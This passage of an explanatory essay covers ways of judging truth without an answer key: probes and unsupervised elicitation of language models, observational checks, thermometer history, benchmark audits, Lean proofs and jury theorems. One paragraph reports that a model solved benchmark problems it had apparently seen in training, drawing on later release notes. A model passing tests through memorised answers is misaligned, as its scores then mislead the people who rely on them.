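The first part of the penalty is zero when the scores add up to one. The second part stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5, because that would give a penalty of 0.25, while scores of 0.99 and 0.01 would give 0.0001. Swapping those two scores does not change the penalty, so even a perfect probe would not show which end of its scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80% on many datasets, but only about 62% for GPT-J, the one model in their study built like today's chatbots.

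When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple facts and their negations, using Meta's LLaMA model, the penalty was close to zero but accuracy was only 50 to 57%. A probe cannot score below 50% because the researchers count whichever end of the scale gives the better result. In one layer of the model, the average score was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one, although only about half of each were true, so the probe was mostly detecting the word "not". Burns and colleagues had included a step to prevent this, but it didn't work here.

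A better version of that step might solve the problem with "not", but Levinstein and Herrmann also object more generally that many properties besides truth distinguish a statement from its negation. For example, a probe that detected whether most people believe a statement could give a high score to "the Great Wall of China is visible from space" and a low score to its negation, and the two scores would add up to one. Adding further rules of probability would exclude some of these properties, but not all.

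### Training a model on labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that requires more than the absence of contradictions. The method starts with unlabelled claims and a model that has learned from text but has had no further training. It then searches for the true-or-false labels that the model can most easily predict from one another. If most of the labels fit a single idea, such as correct arithmetic, the model can predict each label from the others.

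Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the researchers add simple rules, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be correct. The search begins with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It usually keeps a change only if the whole set becomes more predictable or less contradictory. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

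The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new questions. The outside labels came from one human annotator per question for the third task and from the answer key for the others.

| Task | Burns and colleagues' method | Labels that fit together | Labels from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
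| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is male | not tested | 79.7 | 80.5 |

On the blog task, the labels from five human annotators were perfectly consistent but only 60% correct. The result for misconceptions probably matters most for the worry about popular errors. The method did almost as well there as training on the answer key, whereas it should have done badly if it just recovered what most people believe. But people have already exposed these misconceptions, or there would be no key, and the model has presumably read many of the corrections. The result is much weaker evidence about errors that nobody has noticed yet.

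Agreement among the labels seems to work here for the reason Lewis gave. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory in which the model's earlier training provides the starting probabilities, and coherence discourages labels that are unlikely given that training. The search uses no labels, but the authors call the whole process semi-supervised. The model's first guesses have some credibility because it learned them from an enormous amount of human writing, which is also a source of shared mistakes.

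The method can't find an idea that the model doesn't already connect with the task. Wen and colleagues imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing at that person's choices. The result shows that the labels converge on the model's idea of a good poem, whatever the user had in mind. The failure is hardly a defect, since nobody could have known about the preference.

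Two 2026 follow-ups make the original results look less remarkable. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that simpler methods recover most of the benefit of training on correct labels, so the elaborate search may be unnecessary. This held with about 2,000 training examples but not with about 30,000, where correct labels had a clearer advantage, probably because the larger set taught the model something new. They also warned that such methods may fail where false human beliefs are prominent and consistent.

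In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of this kind on harder material. One was a method related to Wen and colleagues' search that needs less compute. When they added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually made a difference of less than 5 points. The methods seemed to pick up whatever feature was most prominent to the model. When the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

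The researchers also mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about what a government ought to do. The value judgements had no agreed answer, so the researchers wanted middling scores for them, but the methods gave them scores about as confident as those for the maths. Some of these datasets are artificial, and the tests didn't cover methods that retrain the whole model, as Wen and colleagues' method does. Even so, the tests show that a set of labels can fit together well because it tracks something other than truth.

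Canavan and colleagues discovered this only because they had correct answers to compare with the labels. A company might want to use such a method to detect when AI systems break the law in ways people would overlook, but it would have no correct answers to check the labels against. If the labels were consistently wrong, the company might not find out until after the harm had occurred.

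## Checking claims against observation

A set of beliefs can be consistent and still wrong, so someone has to compare it with the world. The usual way is to turn a claim into a prediction, record what happens and revise the belief.

Suppose a gardener finds holes in her lettuces. She thinks there is a 60% chance that slugs made them and a 40% chance that birds did. If slugs did it, she expects an 80% chance of slime on the leaves tomorrow morning. If birds did it, she puts the chance of slime at 10%, since a slug might pass by anyway. If she finds slime, the probability of slugs rises to 92%. If she doesn't, it falls to 25%.

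The prediction is useful because slime is eight times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. Predicting more holes tomorrow would be useless, because slugs and birds both make holes. She should also decide before looking what would count as evidence against her explanation. Otherwise, if she finds clean leaves, she might explain them away by telling herself that rain washed the slime off.

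Recognising slime is also a human judgement, and she could get it wrong, but it is much easier than working out from the holes alone what made them. Checking by observation mostly works by replacing a hard judgement with an easier one.

### When a prediction fails

A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but often not what. Someone who thinks a light bulb works might test it in an old lamp. The test also relies on the lamp working, which philosophers call an auxiliary assumption. Suppose he is 90% sure of the bulb and, separately, 60% sure of the lamp. If the bulb stays dark, the probability that it works falls only to 78%, while the probability that the lamp works falls to 13%. He can then try the bulb in a lamp he has just seen working.

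The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists always test a theory together with other theories and assumptions about their instruments. In 1951, Quine extended the point to beliefs in general, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs.

When a prediction has failed, astronomers have sometimes been right to blame an auxiliary assumption and sometimes wrong. In the 1840s, Uranus was not quite where Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there was no planet beyond Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, so he again proposed an unseen planet, this time near the Sun. Nobody found it. The error was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity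 explained Mercury's orbit in 1915.

Quine was right that people can always keep a belief despite contrary observations, but doing so becomes less reasonable as those observations accumulate. If a bulb doesn't light in one lamp, someone who believes the bulb works may be right to blame the lamp. But if it also fails in four other lamps, he can keep that belief only by assuming that all five are faulty.

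### Expectation and missing feedback

People also tend to see what they expect. In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which he detected by a slight brightening of a faint light. Many other scientists then saw the brightening too. In 1904, the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed. Blondlot's team kept reporting the same results.

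Expectations influence observation most when the signal is faint. They can't determine everything people see, because people are sometimes surprised, and Wood needed observation to expose the mistake. The standard precaution is to keep observers from knowing which result the theory predicts, as Wood secretly did.

For many claims, there is nothing to observe, or the result comes too late. Nobody will learn what Caesar ate on his last morning. Feedback can also be one-sided. If an employer hires 20 of 100 applicants and 15 do well, she may conclude that she is good at choosing people. But she never sees how the other 80 would have done. If 75 of the 100 would have done well, choosing at random would have worked just as well on average.

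### How thermometers came to overrule touch

The first thermometer makers had no correct thermometer to check theirs against. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists still developed thermometers they could trust. NYU lecture notes on the book quote the astronomer Edmond Halley, who complained in 1693 that every workman kept his own standard, so Halley couldn't tell what a thermometer's degrees meant.

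People first judged temperature by touch. The earliest instruments, called thermoscopes, had no numbers and showed only whether one thing was hotter than another. People could trust them because the liquid moved one way for things that felt hot and the other way for things that felt cold.

Touch can give contradictory results, though. A well-known example appears in another set of NYU notes. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives a single reading. People therefore had good reason to trust the instrument over their hands in this case, even though they had first trusted it because it agreed with their hands. They still relied on touch in obvious cases, and would have thrown away a thermoscope that showed snow as hotter than boiling soup.

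To put numbers on the scale, makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Around 1600, the physician Sanctorius used snow and a candle flame. A Florentine academy later used the most severe winter cold, a poor choice because some winters are colder than others. Someone can test a fixed point with just a thermoscope, which has no numbered scale, by marking the level of the liquid in melting ice and checking a month later whether it stops at the same mark in fresh ice. This relies on the auxiliary assumption that the glass hasn't changed shape, which they can test with a second instrument. Boiling water was less steady than makers had hoped, because water can get hotter than its usual boiling point without boiling. The steam above it was steadier.

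The next difficulty was the scale between the fixed points. If makers mark 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling and divide the space evenly, instruments with different liquids agree at both ends but not in between. A table from Chang's book, in the NYU notes on his second chapter, shows how much they differ:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
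| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these liquids can expand evenly as the temperature rises. To find out which, someone would have to compare each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, which only a correct thermometer could show. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

One attempted solution was to mix water at 0° with an equal weight of water at 100° and assume the mixture would be at 50°. But this works only if water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. As a commenter objects in *On inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, the amount can depend on the starting temperature. To measure how it varies, a scientist would again need a thermometer.

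In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers by comparing instruments of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed even when they contained air at different densities, so he preferred them. Regnault called this agreement comparability. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes it as a minimal condition for a measurable quantity, since one situation can't have several temperatures at once.

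Regnault tested thermometers with thermometers, so the procedure was circular in a sense. But unlike Roxanne, who checked her petrol gauge only against itself, he could have got a bad result, and for mercury he did. Passing didn't prove that air thermometers were correct, because they could all have shared the same error. According to the NYU notes on Chang's third chapter, Regnault also never showed that air expands evenly, and he tested only up to about 340 °C.

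Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists accept a standard that they can't fully justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. Somebody who insisted on proving that touch was reliable before using it would never have built a thermometer. At each stage people still had to judge when the evidence was good enough, because Regnault could always have varied one more condition.

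The history of the thermometer is encouraging for anyone who wants to use fallible judgement as a benchmark, but temperature differs from truth in important ways. A robbery happens only once, so investigators can't repeat it as scientists can melt more ice. A thermometer works in soup, snow and bathwater because temperature affects the liquid inside it in the same way each time. True claims about robberies, vaccines and Roman breakfasts have no common effect that an instrument could register. The choice of a temperature scale is also partly a convention, so scientists could settle it by asking which scale made the laws of physics simplest. They can't settle who committed a robbery that way. People can therefore build better standards for one kind of claim at a time, but the thermometer's history gives no reason to expect a general instrument for truth.

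### When experience makes people reliable

A person can also correct their own judgement in this way. A cook who guesses an oven's temperature and then looks at the dial will probably get better at guessing. But people can spend decades in a job without improving their judgement.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain the difference in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for his work on errors in intuition, while Klein, according to McKinsey's *Strategic decisions*, had studied how well it can work in fields such as firefighting and intensive care. They agreed that the quality of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the expert has had to learn its patterns. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, similarly say that people need immediate and accurate feedback, which experience can provide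 only if the task is predictable.

A job can meet these conditions for one kind of judgement but not another. LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a study guide to Kahneman's book, gives the example of psychotherapists. They see at once how a patient reacts to a remark, but may wait years to find out whether a long treatment worked, and even then the result is often unclear.

Feedback can mislead too. The psychologist Robin Hogarth told the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed remarkably good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor examined their tongues with his fingers and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. His predictions came true, but this wasn't evidence of diagnostic skill.

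Forecasting records broadly fit this account. Weather forecasters, who get daily feedback, are well calibrated. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades, and reported in 2005 that they did little better than someone who gives every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules. Political events may just be harder to predict than rain, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to feedback. But some people were consistently much better than others in forecasting tournaments that Tetlock helped to run from 2011, where most questions were settled within a year, so political forecasting is not pure luck, at least over short periods.

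The number of results matters as well as how quickly they arrive. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time will usually score between 72% and 88% on 100 yes-or-no forecasts. If she makes one forecast a day, she can find out how good she is in a little over three months. An equally able analyst who makes four forecasts a year has only 16 results after four years, and could easily score anywhere from 60% to 100%.

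Experts can feel certain and still be wrong, so it is more useful to ask what they have been predicting and how soon they found out whether they were right.

### Later cancers in a screening trial

People can also test a machine's work by waiting to see what happens. Comparing an AI system's reading of a mammogram with a radiologist's shows only whether they agree, but some of the cancers that a screening misses will become apparent later.

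Researchers in MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, checked screening results against later diagnoses. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening finds nothing, either before the next round or within two years of the last round. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, according to Lund University, AI risk scores determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

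| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), and the other figures come from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*. The researchers concluded that AI support was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin they set in advance.

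ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further and says that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That seems too strong. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance.

Together, the sensitivity figures and the interval cancer counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. So the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers in the next two years. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later still. Others might never have caused any harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Two years of follow-up can't show how many were of each kind.

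The outcome itself also depends on human judgement. A pathologist has to decide whether a tissue sample is cancerous, though she has much better evidence than a radiologist looking at a mammogram. Someone also has to judge whether a tumour diagnosed 20 months after screening was visible at the time or grew afterwards. And because radiologists took part in both groups, the trial tested a way of working with AI and doesn't show how accurate the AI would be alone.

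### Tests for software

Software gives much faster feedback than cancer screening. Programmers can write tests that run a program and compare its output with the output they want, so code written by a machine passes or fails within minutes without anyone having to judge it.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such problems that AI developers widely used to measure coding ability. In each one, a model has to fix a real fault in a public software project, and its fix is run against tests it can't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, while others check that everything else still works. Three experienced engineers separately reviewed each problem before it went into the set in 2024.

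Even so, many of the tests were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. The audit covered only problems the model struggled with, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for all 500 problems in the benchmark, but the flawed problems it found make up at least 16% of the full set.

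In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a model could fix the fault and still fail because it chose another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, the tests for one problem covered three faults, though its description included only one.

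A pass could also be misleading, because models had apparently seen some of the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning included details from the project's later release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% were broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that let incomplete fixes through. Human engineers thought this was the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in an AI-assisted review.

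Deciding what to test takes judgement, even though running the test doesn't. Someone has to work out what the problem description requires, including what a sensible programmer would take for granted, and check that the tests cover all of it and nothing more. Three reviewers per problem weren't enough to get this right.

### Machine-checked proofs

Software tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, whereas a mathematical proof covers every case. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. It rejects any step that doesn't follow, even one that looks convincing to a reader.

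In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that "many of the proofs" come with Lean versions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof.

One sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts the day after their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most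 of the results to be correct or fixable, and worries mainly about the proofs not checked in Lean.

A Lean check has limits too, because it can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, if a user declares 2 and 3 as natural numbers, then 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean, since there are no negative natural numbers. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore become a different claim, and Lean may accept a valid proof of that claim.

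The proof checker Lean can accept a statement that doesn't mean the same as the original. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports tests of eight AI systems that translated 227 university-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of one system's translations as well formed, but only 57.7% also satisfied two AI judges that they meant the same as the original. People reviewed all the translations the judges rejected and confirmed that most were wrong. Newer models did much better, with 83% accepted for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts compared 494 machine-written Lean statements with the research papers they came from and found that 21 didn't match, although Lean had accepted proofs of all 494.

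On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this match is often much less work than checking a proof. One of the most important results, about the Riemann zeta function, has a 199-page proof, but its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function. A specialist who reads those nine lines carefully can rely on the computer to check most of the rest.

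A written proof may be wrong even if the formal statement is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, whereas the original expression is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but someone who saw only that the Lean proof had passed might have thought the written proof was correct too.

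Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow that OpenAI released in September. At one point, the Lean version proves a weaker estimate than the paper does, by a different method. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. The mismatches may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians who want to reuse the written argument still have to check it themselves.

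Lean also can't show whether a result is new. After an earlier OpenAI release, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The experts could tell because they had read the proofs and knew the literature.

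## What agreement, majority and unanimity show about truth

For many claims there is no proof to check and nothing more to observe, but people can still ask someone else. A patient gets a second opinion, and a court relies on twelve jurors instead of one. In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out conditions under which adding judges makes the answer more reliable.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

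Condorcet's theorem applies to yes-or-no questions with a correct answer. It assumes that the judges err independently and all have the same chance of being right, which is above 50%. The chance that the majority is right then rises towards 100% as the number of judges grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. A single toss often lands on the wrong side, but the majority of tosses in a long series rarely does.

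If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all five are right is 0.6 to the power of 5, or 7.8%. The chance that exactly four are right is 25.9%, and the chance that exactly three are right is 34.6%, so the majority is right 68% of the time. All five are wrong only 1% of the time, so they are unanimous on about 9% of questions and right on 88% of those.

Close votes are much weaker evidence. When the five judges split three to two, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as one judge alone, because two votes on each side cancel out. A four-to-one majority is right 77% of the time.

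By the same arithmetic, if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time and a unanimous verdict about 12%. Adding judges makes this worse, and the majority on a panel of 101 would be right about 2% of the time. The votes alone don't show whether the judges are usually right or usually wrong.

Adding weaker judges can also make a group's verdict less accurate. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time is joined by two people who are each right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time, because the two can outvote the expert.

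### When judges share their mistakes

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to satisfy. A secret ballot stops jurors from copying one another's votes, but they have all heard the same witnesses. If one witness lied convincingly, she probably fooled several jurors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other causes of error that jurors can share, including their concepts and methods, and the heat or noise in the room.

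Suppose three quarters of the questions are straightforward, and each judge is right 70% of the time on those. The rest are misleading, like whether Rome is farther north than New York, and each judge is right only 30% of the time. Within each kind of question, the judges err independently. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but the panel's majority is right less often than the majority of Condorcet's panel.

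| Panel | All five agree | Right when all five agree | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% | 9% | 88% | 68% | 98% |
| Right 70% on most questions, 30% on misleading ones | 17% | 74% | 67% | 75% |
| One judge, right 60%, and her copies | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Independent, each right 40% | 9% | 12% | 32% | 2% |

The misleading questions barely affect the accuracy of the majority of a five-judge panel, but they more than double the error rate of unanimous verdicts, from 12% to 26%. With 101 judges, the majority is almost always right on the straightforward questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right 75% of the time overall, and adding more judges would not raise that figure.

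Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a general version of this in 2013. Under their assumptions, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but the evidence their members share limits how accurate they can become. As a group grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the shared circumstances, including that evidence, favour the truth, plus half the chance that they favour neither side.

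Condorcet's conclusion depends on assuming that judges err independently and that they do better than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that these two assumptions are almost never justified together. Errors are likely to be independent only if we hold fixed everything the judges have in common, including any misleading evidence. But judges usually do worse than chance when the evidence is misleading, so we can't assume that they do better than chance whatever the circumstances.

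Discussion makes each judge better informed, but it also makes their judgements less independent. If five doctors study the same blood test together, a laboratory mix-up would mislead all of them. Their agreement would be much better evidence if each had ordered a separate test.

### When unanimity lowers confidence

Agreement can be so complete that it suggests the procedure is flawed. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with police identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit out of a row of people.

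Gunn and colleagues take their figures from an earlier experiment. When the culprit was present, 48% of witnesses failed to pick him. When he was absent, 80% picked someone anyway. If they chose at random from a row of six, about 13% of all witnesses would pick an innocent suspect. Gunn and colleagues also suppose that a small share of parades are biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description or because the police hint at him. In a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time whether he is guilty or not. They assume that half of all suspects are guilty.

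The table applies their formula to suspects whom every witness has picked.

| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Guilty if no parades are biased | Guilty if 1 in 10,000 is biased | Guilty if 1 in 100 is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 13 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 51.9% |

If one identity parade in 100 is biased, confidence in a unanimous identification peaks at three witnesses and never reaches 95%. If one in 10,000 is biased, it peaks at five, and ten unanimous witnesses provide weaker evidence than three.

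Fair parades hardly ever produce ten identifications out of ten. Even if the suspect is guilty, each witness misses him nearly half the time, so the chance that all ten identify him is only about 0.14%. In a biased parade, the chance is 35%. So although only one parade in 100 is biased, about 83% of parades with ten identifications out of ten are biased.

Dissent can therefore strengthen the case against a suspect. If seven of ten witnesses pick him, the same formula gives a 99.5% chance that he is guilty, compared with 58.5% if all ten do. The chance is higher with three dissenters because a biased parade would seldom produce that many.

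In this model, as more witnesses unanimously identify the suspect, the probability of guilt falls back towards its starting value of 50%, because a biased identity parade gives no information either way. Unanimity therefore never becomes evidence of innocence. The effect also depends on the witnesses being unreliable. Ten independent judges who are each right 99% of the time would all be right on about 90% of questions, so it isn't suspicious when ten people agree that a lamp is on.

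In the model, bias affects either every witness or none. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that the police might run a parade properly for some witnesses and badly for others, which would make unanimity less suspicious. They chose the rates of bias to illustrate the effect, though they suspect that rates below 1% are too optimistic.

*When Consensus Acquits* finds the same idea in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that had 23 judges in most capital cases, acquitted a defendant if all of them found him guilty. A conviction required at least 13 votes and at least one dissent. The Talmud's own explanation is that the court had to wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. The paper argues that the rule makes sense when someone may have gained control of the whole panel, because a controlled panel and a sound one are hardest to tell apart when everyone agrees.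 But whoever controlled the panel could get round the rule by telling one judge to dissent.

Repeating a test on a machine has a similar limit. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that it does so in all 64 independent runs is at most about 1 in 3 × 10^38. But Gunn and colleagues estimate a chance of roughly 1 in 4 trillion that, over a month, a memory error changes the program so that it passes every number, and more runs can't reduce that risk.

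### Requiring unanimity

So far, each judge has reported what she thinks. Jurors may have a reason not to, because they care about the verdict and know how the court will combine their votes.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring unanimity can lead juries to convict more innocent people and also acquit more guilty ones, though many people think it protects the innocent and frees more of the guilty. Suppose a juror privately leans towards innocence. If a conviction needs all twelve votes, hers makes a difference only when the other eleven vote guilty. Eleven people would then apparently have seen signs of guilt, which should outweigh her own doubt, so she votes guilty. But the others can reason the same way, and then their votes no longer show what they saw.

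In a simple version with invented figures, half of defendants are guilty, each juror's private impression is right 70% of the time, and jurors think both kinds of error are equally bad. The jury acquits if it falls short of the votes required to convict. Suppose conviction requires all twelve votes and no juror can do better by changing her strategy. A juror whose private impression is that the defendant is innocent then votes guilty about 82% of the time.

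| Rule for a jury of twelve | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, jurors vote their own impression | less than 0.001% | 99% |
| Unanimity, jurors vote strategically | 21% | 48% |
| Seven votes, jurors vote their own impression | 4% | 12% |

A larger jury that must reach a unanimous verdict can convict more innocent people. In this example, when jurors vote strategically, juries of three convict 14% of innocent defendants and juries of twelve convict 21%.

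*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) defends the unanimity rule by taking account of mistrials and communication among jurors. In real courts, a single holdout often causes a mistrial rather than an acquittal, and jurors who can ask the others what they noticed don't have to infer it from how they would vote.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) looked for this kind of voting in the laboratory. It tested groups of three and six people on a problem like a jury's, under majority and unanimity rules, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory described individual votes well but group decisions less well, so it would be rash to apply its predicted error rates to real juries.

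People who label data separately, with no say in a joint verdict, have little reason to vote this way. But if an employer pays them for matching the majority, they have another reason to misreport what they think, because they earn more by guessing what others will say.

### Estimating who is accurate without an answer key

A majority vote counts the expert and the novice equally. Weighting votes by each person's accuracy would be better, but measuring accuracy normally requires questions whose answers are already known.

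Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate both at once. They were interested in patient records, where several people may record the same fact and nobody knows the true answer. Their method needs several judges who answer many of the same questions. The steps, which Toloka sets out in its software documentation, are roughly as follows:

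1. Make a first guess at the answers, for instance by taking the majority's answer to each question.
2. Treat these guesses as an answer key and estimate each judge's error rates, along with how common each answer is.
3. Use the error rates to work out the probability of each answer to each question, giving more weight to the more accurate judges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now with probabilities in place of the first guesses, until the figures stop changing.

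Suppose the method estimates that two judges are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. The two better judges answer yes to a question and the other three answer no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, each yes multiplies the odds of yes by 9, and each no divides them by 1.5. The odds are then 81 to 3.375, or 24 to 1, so the answer is probably yes even though the majority said no.

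The method also estimates separate error rates for each true answer. If a nurse reports a fever in 95% of patients who have one and in 50% of those who don't, her "yes" is weak evidence of a fever, but her "no" divides the odds of one by ten.

People's rates of agreement can be used to work out how accurate they are, even when the true answers are unknown. Take three judges, A, B and C, who err independently and are equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. If A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, then the judges must be right either 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, or 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. Both sets of accuracies produce the same agreement rates, so anyone using this method has to assume that the judges are mostly right. Burns's probe for truth inside a language model had the same ambiguity about which end of its scale meant "true".

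Copying does more damage. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, B is right 60% of the time, and C copies B. B and C always agree with each other, and each agrees with A on 58% of questions. The same calculation then implies that B and C are right 100% of the time and A only 58%. Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that errors are independent, so it can give high accuracy estimates to judges who merely share a source. It is better than a majority vote when some judges make careless errors independently, but can be worse when a group of them has learned the same mistake.

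### The surprisingly popular answer

Estimating error rates requires many questions, so it doesn't help with a single historical dispute or legal case. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed instead asking each person for their own answer and how they expect other people to answer. Their method selects the answer that more people give than the group predicted.

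Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is the state's most famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. People who say no mostly know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many others don't know this, so they also expect many yes votes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predict. RetailWire reports that about a third of a group of MIT students gave the right answer, compared with an apparent prediction of 23%.

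The method can also select the majority's answer. Most people correctly say yes when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. "Yes" was more popular than people predicted, so the method selected it.

Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. On the Philadelphia question, the two sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also constructed two imaginary questions with identical votes and confidence but different correct answers.

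| | Question like Philadelphia | Question like Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
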